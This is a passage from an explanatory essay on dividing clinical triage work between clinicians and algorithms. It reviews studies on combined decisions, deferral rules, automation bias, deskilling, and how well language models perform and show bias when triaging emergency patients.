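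A hospital could avoid the choice by sending patients home only when the physician's judgement and the algorithm's result both support it. This rule would catch every affected patient in the example but clear only 15 of the unaffected ones, half as many as the physician does alone.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives examples with two equally common kinds of case. The human's average loss, a measure of error, is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5, but the human does better on one kind. If the final decision mostly follows the less accurate partner on each kind, the loss is 0.79, worse than either alone. Giving the more accurate partner three-quarters of the weight each time lowers the loss to 0.53, still slightly worse than the algorithm alone.

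If the averages stay the same but the partners' strengths differ more, the same weights give a loss of 0.45, which is lower than either partner's loss alone. But on the kind of case that suits the human, the combination's loss is 0.46, while hers alone would have been 0.35. Some patients will nearly always lose out like this, because a combination can beat the algorithm only if the human judges some patients better, and any weight the algorithm gets for those patients makes their results worse.

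### Different errors on a hospital ward

Clinicians and models make different errors in practice. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, trained a neural network on about 22,000 stays on the general medical wards of a Toronto hospital. Each weekday over four months in 2019, a research assistant asked physicians and nurses which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care before going home. The answers covered 960 stays, and in 61 of them the patient died or needed intensive care. The hospital was not yet using the model, so its warnings could not influence the answers.

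The researchers repeatedly drew one clinician's prediction per stay and compared it with the model's. In a typical draw, 88 patients were flagged as high-risk by the clinician, the model or both, but only 11 were flagged by both. Clinicians identified about 33% of the patients who died or needed intensive care, and the model identified about 25% at its alarm threshold. Combining the two sets of flags identified 49%. About one in three patients in the combined group had the outcome, which roughly met the hospital staff's limit of two false alarms for each true one.

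The combination's AUC was 0.71, lower than the model's 0.77. This is probably because the combined flag is only a yes or no, while the model can rank patients by risk, so the lower AUC is weak evidence against the combination.

For ruling out an emergency, patients whom neither the clinician nor the model flagged matter more than those flagged by either. Among patients whom both rated as low risk, 3.7% died or needed intensive care, compared with 6.4% of all patients. This low-risk group included about half of all the patients who died or needed intensive care. Agreement between the clinician and the model therefore does not guarantee safety, because both can miss the same patients.

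The gain also came from a fixed rule that researchers applied afterwards. Such a rule doesn't always help. At Mount Sinai, adding the nurses' votes to the model did not improve its accuracy. Verma and colleagues did not test what clinicians would do if they saw the model's warnings while deciding.

### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and people hired online. It measured differences using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

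On average, humans and algorithms working together did better in the experiments than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A hospital that must keep a human in charge for legal or ethical reasons can therefore still benefit from adding an algorithm.

When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for each. The table shows two of the tasks.

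| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at recognising when the AI is wrong. In one study, participants could hardly tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for correcting the AI's answer.

If this explanation is right, clinicians will be worst at judging a model's advice on the decisions they make badly, which are the decisions hospitals have most reason to buy a model for. An exception may be when clinicians have information that the model lacks. A physician who is poor at weighing blood results can still know that a patient's aortic graft changes the assessment. The average results can't show whether this exception holds, because the experiments varied widely and many gave people no information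 that the AI lacked.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide little evidence on whether dividing tasks this way helps.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review with 420 papers on generative AI, almost all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways too. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked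 only 30 papers at each stage.

### The model advises and the clinician decides

Most hospital models work like the systems in those experiments:

1. Staff enter the patient's details, and the model turns them into a risk or a recommendation.
2. A clinician sees the model's output as well as the patient.
3. The clinician decides, and is free to disagree with the model.

The clinician can use all the information the model has and anything else she notices. This is the arrangement's main strength, but she has to combine the two correctly under time pressure.

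In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists received an AI prediction and whether they received contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not on average.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. This leads to double counting, because a radiologist who has already seen a shadow counts the AI's detection of the same shadow as new evidence.

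Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give each case to a human alone or to the AI alone than to an AI-assisted human. The August 2026 version of their paper reports the same two effects of the information.

Advice from algorithms has had more encouraging results in emergency triage. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues evaluated a triage tool at three emergency departments of one American health system. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, current medical problems and means of arrival to recommend a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe the method in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026). The tool recommends level 1 or 2 if the probability of critical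 care or emergency surgery is high enough. Otherwise, it recommends 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short written explanation, and can choose a different level.

The researchers compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
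| Patients given level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients given level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other changes, researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. Nurses had moved many patients out of the crowded middle level, and less urgent patients can often go to a fast-track area. Nurses also became better at recognising patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care, according to the news article *What if AI ran ER triage?*. This improvement matters because a department could shorten stays just by giving everyone a less urgent level.

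But a before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes. The departments introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital. Taylor also warned that the nurses who agreed with the tool most often may have been better clinicians, so their results are weak evidence that following the tool makes a nurse more accurate. Levin and two of his co-authors work for Danaher Diagnostics, a commercial company.

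### The model clears patients and clinicians see the rest

The proposed division of labour would go further and let a model rule out emergencies by itself:

1. Staff or machines collect the inputs.
2. The model calculates the patient's risk.
3. If the risk is below the cut-off, the patient goes home or leaves the urgent queue without seeing a physician.
4. Physicians examine everyone else.

When patients are sent home on a score alone, physicians save time and the same cut-off applies to everyone, but nobody has a chance to notice information the score leaves out. The man with the aortic graft and one black stool, for example, scores 1. A physician who treated that score as advice might still ask about the scar on his abdomen.

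Suppose a model clears 2,000 patients with an average risk of 1%, so 20 of them have a dangerous bleed, and that physicians who examined all 2,000 would have recognised five of the 20. A validation study would find the 20 misses but would not show that physicians could have caught five of them. To find that out, a hospital would need physicians to examine at least a random sample of the cleared patients. A sample of 100 would include only about one dangerous bleed, so the hospital would need a long time to estimate how many misses physicians could prevent.

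A nurse could ask each patient a few fixed questions before discharge, including one about past aortic surgery. This would catch the dangers on the list. The nurse would also have to follow up unexpected answers, so the decision would again involve clinical judgement.

Automatic admission carries less of this risk, because patients admitted by a rule still see doctors and nurses on the ward. The cautious bleeding policy has this advantage because it automated only admissions.

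In breast-cancer screening, software can reduce radiologists' work without replacing them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. AI-supported screening required 44% fewer readings and found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening. The radiologists could also see the software's findings, so the extra detections may have come from its advice. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports giving low-risk patients less human attention but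 doesn't test whether software could screen them alone.

### The model decides or defers

A model could also decide some cases in either direction and defer the others to clinicians. A simple version defers whenever the model is uncertain, but this can waste clinicians' time. If the model has a 20% chance of error on a case and a physician has a 25% chance, deferring makes an error more likely. If the model has a 6% chance and the physician 1%, the physician should probably take the case, even though the model is fairly confident.

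Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, therefore estimate both errors for each case. The method works as follows:

1. Predict how likely the model is to be wrong about the case.
2. Predict how likely clinicians are to be wrong, given how much time they could spend on it.
3. Rank the cases by the difference between the two.
4. Give clinicians the cases in which they have the greatest advantage, and let the model decide the rest.

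Doctors check photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In one study, doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% on these photographs, and an algorithm had one of about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs but did much worse than average on a small number of others. Automating the easy ones also allowed several doctors to check each hard one, so part of the improvement came from second opinions.

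Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that a rule of this kind is the best possible for any given model. The system should hand over a patient with inputs *x* when

E[model's loss | *x*] − E[human's loss | *x*] > *t*,

where E means the average over patients with those inputs. The threshold *t* is zero if clinicians have time for every case in which they are expected to do better, and rises as their time gets shorter. Okati and colleagues also show that the best model for deciding every case may not be the best one for deciding only some. If physicians will always take patients with liver disease, for example, developers can fit the model more closely to everyone else.

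A hospital cannot calculate either average exactly for a new patient, because nobody knows the outcome or what a physician would decide, so Okati and colleagues train a second model to approximate the rule. That model receives only the patient's inputs, so, like any rule for abstaining, it would not hand over the man with the graft to a physician.

Estimates of physicians' error rates can also become outdated if physicians start receiving only the hardest cases, because they may get tired or more skilled.

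There is little evidence on deferral in emergencies. Okati and colleagues tested their method on content moderation and scientific discovery. The retinal photographs are closer to medicine, but a doctor grading one has little outside information to contribute. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that many of medical AI's successes involve self-contained images like these. They put diagnostic error at 1 to 2% in visual specialities and around 15% in many other areas of medicine.

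### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when one's own judgement or a little more checking would have led to a better decision. Sokol and colleagues argue that current tools encourage it by giving doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own reasoning.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience only partly protected them from wrong suggestions.

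Training people about AI may not be enough either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial was small, and the physicians could not examine a patient, which might have alerted them to some of the errors.

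*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's errors. 457 clinicians were given descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding images that highlighted what the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss, even when the

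 images pointed to something irrelevant.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they see an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice first, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, although participants liked them less.

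A triage system could similarly have the nurse enter a triage level before it displayed its own. This would also record the nurse's independent judgement, so the hospital could check whether her disagreements with the model were informative. It would take a few extra seconds per patient, and no emergency department in the studies above tested it.

### Ignoring correct advice

Clinicians can also lose the benefit of a model by paying too little attention to it, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did. Verma and colleagues describe a machine-learning sepsis alert that was linked to lower mortality only when clinicians confirmed it within three hours, which they did in 38% of cases. Differences between patients may explain some of the difference in mortality, since clinicians probably confirm the clearest cases fastest.

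Staff are more likely to ignore alarms when too many are false, so before setting the model's threshold, Verma and colleagues asked staff how many false alarms they would tolerate. The same precaution would be difficult for a rule-out score, which has to raise many false alarms to avoid missing emergencies. Staff who get used to these false alarms may start to discount the score as a whole.

One tested remedy is to assign staff to check alerts. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied an early-warning system at 19 Californian hospitals. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed each alert and then contacted hospital staff. Deaths among high-risk patients fell after the hospitals introduced the system. The study cannot separate the nurses' effect from that of the predictions, but Verma and colleagues note that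 most early-warning systems have not significantly improved patients' outcomes.

People may also be more willing to use a prediction if they can adjust it, according to work by Dietvorst and others that Donahue and colleagues cite. In triage, the permitted adjustment would have to be large enough for a broken-leg case. A physician who could raise a risk of 1% only to 3% could not make the estimate reflect what she knows about the graft.

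### Losing the skill

Clinicians who rely on a model for long enough may get worse at the task it helps with. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

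The study included 1,443 such patients, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use the software, and the mix of patients examined without it may have changed over those months. All the doctors were experienced, so the study also can't show what happens to someone who learns the procedure with the software from the start.

A similar loss of skill in triage would be hardest to notice under automatic clearing. Physicians would stop seeing patients with minor bleeds, so they would get less practice recognising safe patients. If the model then failed, as the sepsis model did during the pandemic, the hospital would need that skill immediately.

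In the best test of a countermeasure, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish students learning mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken unaided. A version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers largely avoided the later loss. An experienced triage nurse is trying to keep a skill rather than learn one, so a closer equivalent for her might be regular shifts without the tool. However, the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did some examinations unaided.

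## Whether language models remove the limit

A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply. It can take a whole triage note as input and respond with any diagnosis, question or plan, whereas the Glasgow-Blatchford Score takes nine inputs and predicts one outcome.

The man with one black stool and a fabric graft in his aorta scores 1 whether or not anyone knows about the graft. But if the nurse writes "aortic graft 2017" in the note, a language model could connect the graft with the bleeding, because surgical textbooks describe the danger. It could do this even if no form has a box for grafts and the hospital has no records of earlier patients who had one.

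The argument from specification still applies to the note. If two men have identical notes and only one has a graft, which nobody mentioned, a model cannot tell them apart. Many language models include some randomness, so the two men might get different answers, but the difference would be unrelated to which of them has the graft.

Whether language models remove the limit therefore depends on whether they can use an unusual fact in the notes, ask for a missing one, and tell when the question itself is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested the first of these abilities.

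### Using an unusual fact in the notes

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model and an earlier preview version of it. In one experiment, they gave the preview version 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of them. One correct answer was Langerhans-cell histiocytosis, a rare disease, according to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024).

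The model might have seen some of these cases during training, but its accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. A more serious problem is that doctors had already chosen the relevant facts and written them up clearly. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that results on such cases may overstate how well a model would do with ordinary records.

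Their emergency-department experiment avoided much of that problem. The researchers took unedited text from the records of 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three stages of each patient's care, o1 and two experienced physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians then graded the lists without knowing their source. The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

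| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded for 51 patients, and the two physicians succeeded for 42 and 38. With so few patients, o1's true success rate could be from about 56% to 77%. The researchers found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. Grading was partly subjective, since the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. But they could rarely tell the physicians' lists from o1's, so a preference for either is unlikely to explain the result.

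The improvement at later stages is harder to interpret. Brodeur and colleagues write in the preprint that the text at the second stage included the emergency physician's history, examination and reasoning. By the third, it also included the admitting team's assessment and plan. Some of o1's later success may therefore have come from reading clinicians' conclusions. The triage result is less open to this objection, although the triage text did include the nurse's presumptive diagnosis and urgency level.

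The two physicians worked from the same text as o1, which satisfies Meehl's condition that both sides have the same data. They were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can interpret a triage note at least as well as such physicians, but they couldn't look at the patient or ask a question, as an emergency physician at the bedside could.

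### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

A model can pick out an important fact in the notes and still give it too little weight. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version had only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood results. They presented each version in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the text mentioned a barrier to care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. Each time, the tool had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department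 immediately.

Three physicians set the correct levels using clinical guidelines. The study's supplement, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, documents 39 of these assignments, for the 30 scenarios and nine more used in additional tests. In half of the main cases, the physicians considered only one level correct. The table shows the results for those cases.

| Correct level | Responses | Share correct |
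|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The tool undertriaged in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. For patients who could have stayed at home, it overtriaged in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%) but never sent them to an emergency department.

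The undertriage rate is alarming, but it comes from only two scenarios. The tool undertriaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it undertriaged none of 128 responses. We learn little about other illnesses from repeating a scenario 16 or 32 times, so we can't use either result to estimate how often the tool would miss an emergency among real patients. One of the 30 scenarios described a patient with black stools who had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers, but it wasn't among the clear emergencies.

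The asthma patient was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times, and in one version his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. ChatGPT Health's explanation described this as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but gave more weight to his ability to speak in full sentences. A clinician would worry that he was tiring and might soon stop breathing adequately. Adding another input wouldn't have fixed this error, because the tool already had the carbon dioxide result and its explanation interpreted it correctly.

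Adding test results lowered overtriage from 95.3% to 34.4% for patients who could stay at home. In emergencies, undertriage was slightly more common with test results than without them (56.2% against 46.9%), though this could be due to chance. All five undertriaged ketoacidosis responses came from the version with blood results, and some of their explanations included other results that were still normal.

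### Asking for a missing fact

Unlike a points score, a language model can ask a patient, "Have you ever had surgery on your aorta?" But this helps only if the model asks the right question and the patient understands it and knows the answer. In the two studies, the systems received all the information at once and had to give a diagnosis or an urgency level, so the results don't show how well they could find out what was missing.

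Ordinary users may make this harder. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled research in which people left out symptoms and misapplied the system's advice even when it was correct. Sumant Ranji, who directs quality improvement for hospital medicine at a San Francisco hospital, reviewed studies of patient-facing tools and concludes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that human clinicians are still better at real-world triage.

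Basu worries about patients who describe illness in words that a system doesn't recognise, such as a woman who says she feels "just off". If the system measures her medical need by how she speaks, she may wait longer than an equally sick patient who reports "crushing chest pain". A triage nurse can look at her colour and breathing and ask what she means. A language model could ask too, but if it receives only text, it has little other evidence when her answer is vague.

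Language models that also process sound and images might narrow this gap. Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians routinely use information such as how distressed a patient sounds, and cite studies suggesting that current models reason less well about such information than about text.

Some missing facts concern local services rather than the patient. One scenario in the *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards* describes a 45-year-old who has had two brief episodes of numbness in one arm, which can be a warning of a stroke. English guidance requires a specialist assessment within 24 hours. Whether the patient should go to an emergency department depends on whether a clinic can provide that assessment in time, which a consumer tool cannot check. A hospital could remove this limit by connecting its system to the clinic's appointment book.

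### Recognising that the question is wrong

If a triage note mentions iron tablets, a language model could flag them as a possible explanation for a patient's black stool, as a nurse with judgement in Brian Cantwell Smith's sense would. Recognising that a system is answering the wrong question is harder. For example, a system might estimate transfusion risk for a woman with advanced cancer when it may be more important to find out whether she wants a transfusion.

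Current triage studies rarely allow such an answer. The prompt for ChatGPT Health required it to choose one of four levels, so it could not recommend, for example, seeing a doctor tomorrow but going to hospital tonight if the breathing gets worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a more open conversation might have produced such advice.

One of their results suggests that the system did not reliably separate relevant from irrelevant information. When a patient reported suicidal thoughts, the tool showed a message about a crisis line in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone. When the researchers added normal test results, it showed the message in none of the 16. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. A separate safety filter may control this message, in which case the result is weaker evidence about the language model's own reasoning, but a patient would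 experience the same failure.

### Which limits remain

The specification argument still fully applies to unrecorded facts. A language model's builders no longer have to anticipate each fact, but someone or something still has to find it and put it into the model's input. If the nurse doesn't ask about the graft and the old surgical record is at another hospital, the model has no more information about the graft than the points score does.

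Rare facts are a much smaller problem than they were, because a language model can use general medical knowledge to suspect danger without local precedents. But that knowledge doesn't provide an accurate probability. A model might correctly suspect that a graft is bleeding and still have no sound basis for putting the risk at 20% rather than 80%.

Language models may also cope better than conventional machine learning when the patient population changes. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found them more robust in emergency triage to missing data and to differences between training and test patients. A hospital could also describe a new outbreak in the model's instructions without waiting months for outcomes. It would need to, because a model does not automatically learn about events after its training data ends, which for the preview version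 of o1 was October 2023.

Medical texts describe asthma as a danger in pneumonia, so a language model trained on them may avoid the 1990s pneumonia model's mistake. But if a hospital trained it further on records in which intensive care had protected patients with asthma, it could learn the same misleading pattern.

### Labels and wording

Facts that a score leaves out cannot affect its result. The Glasgow-Blatchford total is the same whether a note calls the patient "pleasant" or "a frequent flyer", hospital slang for someone who visits often. A language model has to change its answer when a relevant fact changes, but not when only the wording does. Accepting a wider range of inputs also increases the number of irrelevant details that can affect the result.

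UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) announced a study of this problem, whose results Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes in more detail. The researchers used real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse.
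2. They asked language models which patient should have priority.
3. They added one detail to the summary of the patient who later got worse, such as a history of frequent emergency visits.
4. They counted how often the models then switched priority to the other patient.

Given neutral clinical information, the models chose the patient who later got worse much more often than chance would predict. The summaries therefore contained useful information beyond what the researchers had used to match the pairs. ExpertTest uses similar reasoning to detect what physicians know beyond a score's inputs.

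The effects of 18 kinds of added detail varied widely between models across 221,556 comparisons. Describing someone as a heavy user of the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and dataset, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a psychiatric history caused harmful switches in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

Those percentages do not measure how many extra patients a hospital would harm. The researchers added the label only to the patient who later got worse, so a switch could only be a mistake. Adding it to the other patient might have corrected some choices. A history of frequent visits might also be evidence about risk in some hospitals, in which case a model should use it.

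The comparison of different wordings is stronger evidence of bias, because tone should not determine which of two patients a doctor sees first. The researchers expressed the same idea in neutral language, such as "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions", and in stigmatising language. The stigmatising wording increased harmful switches in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

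This also happens to clinicians. Physicians at American veterans' hospitals were less likely to test for a clot when the triage note mentioned heart failure. If a tired nurse writes a dismissive note, a language model that reads it may repeat her mistake. The model's output would then look like an independent second opinion, even though it was based on her note.

Remarks from relatives can have a similar effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in cases where two urgency levels were reasonable, 13.3% of ChatGPT Health's recommendations shifted when a relative played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without such a comment. Most of the shifted recommendations were still medically acceptable, and the comments had no significant effect in clear cases. Race and sex had no significant effect either, but the study was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

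### Can a language model rule out an emergency?

Ruling out an emergency is a different task from naming the most likely diagnosis. A patient with black stools probably has an ulcer, but a physician who wants to send him home also has to consider the less likely causes that could kill him.

The *Science* study did not test that decision. According to the preprint, all the emergency patients went on to a general medical ward or intensive care, so the study had no discharged patients to check for missed emergencies. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go, more than about diagnostic accuracy.

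A separate part of the study came closer to measuring how well the model rules out emergencies. Using the triage information from 18 teaching cases, the researchers measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included. The preview version of o1, which did better than physicians at naming diagnoses, included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than physicians or the older GPT-4 model. In about a quarter of the cases, it included no more than 62%.

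Ruling out an emergency also requires reliable estimates of small risks. In another experiment, the preview version estimated the probability of disease in five primary-care cases. Its estimates varied less than those of 553 clinicians and were slightly better overall than GPT-4's. That consistency is promising, but five cases are too few to show whether about 1% of patients assigned a 1% risk by a model have the disease.

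Studies of newer models still report too many misses. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three systems on respiratory questions. Each produced 50 responses to high-risk scenarios.

| System | High-risk responses undertriaged | All warning signs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
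| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

The best system's true undertriage rate could be from about 2% to 19%, even if we treat the 50 responses as independent. The sensitivity target for the bleeding score allows misses in only 1% of affected patients. Written scenarios differ from hospital patients, but this result gives no reason to assume that a newer model is safe enough to decide who can go home.

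Language models may have improved at triage since the first versions of ChatGPT. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, physicians judged triage unsafe for 41% of 37 emergency patients with ChatGPT 3.5, 22% with ChatGPT 4.0, and 14% with Ada, a symptom checker. The studies used different cases and standards, so the fall from 41% to 8% doesn't directly measure progress.

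Performance also depends on the condition and the decision being studied. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models were 89.11% accurate overall. They usually recognised scenarios that required immediate emergency care, but more often confused routine outpatient care with observation at home. Half of the 50 scenarios were emergencies, so recommending emergency care every time would have been 50% accurate and missed no emergencies. As with the bleeding score, the harder test is how many people a system can safely identify as not needing emergency care.

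A system can do better if its builders give it local rules and examples. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested this on 236 real triage encounters at a Hong Kong hospital. For each patient, their software retrieved relevant sections of the local triage guideline and similar cases from a database of 3,000 visits. It gave these and the nurse's note to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which assigned one of five urgency levels.

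Experienced nurses had agreed on a reference level for each case. Retrieval raised the model's accuracy from 54.2% to 80.2%. When the researchers combined the five levels into three groups, overtriage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%, and undertriage, already low, fell from 1.7% to 1.3%.

A system can agree with other nurses and still miss patients who are seriously ill, so Wong and Wong also looked at what happened to 226 of the patients. Of the 130 who turned out to be at high risk, the system identified 124 and the nurses who had originally triaged them identified 117. The system raised no more false alarms than the nurses.

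The seven additional patients are a good reason to try such a system as a second check on a nurse's decision. But it still missed six of the 130, or 4.6%, and the true rate could be nearly 10%. Those misses would leave the nurse's decision unchanged if the system were used only to raise a patient's urgency, but if it could send patients home by itself, some of them might leave with a dangerous illness.

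On this evidence, current language models are weak at ruling out emergencies on their own. They look more useful for flagging a worrying fact in a record and prompting a clinician to reconsider, which is closer to the part of triage that the proposed division of labour reserves for people.
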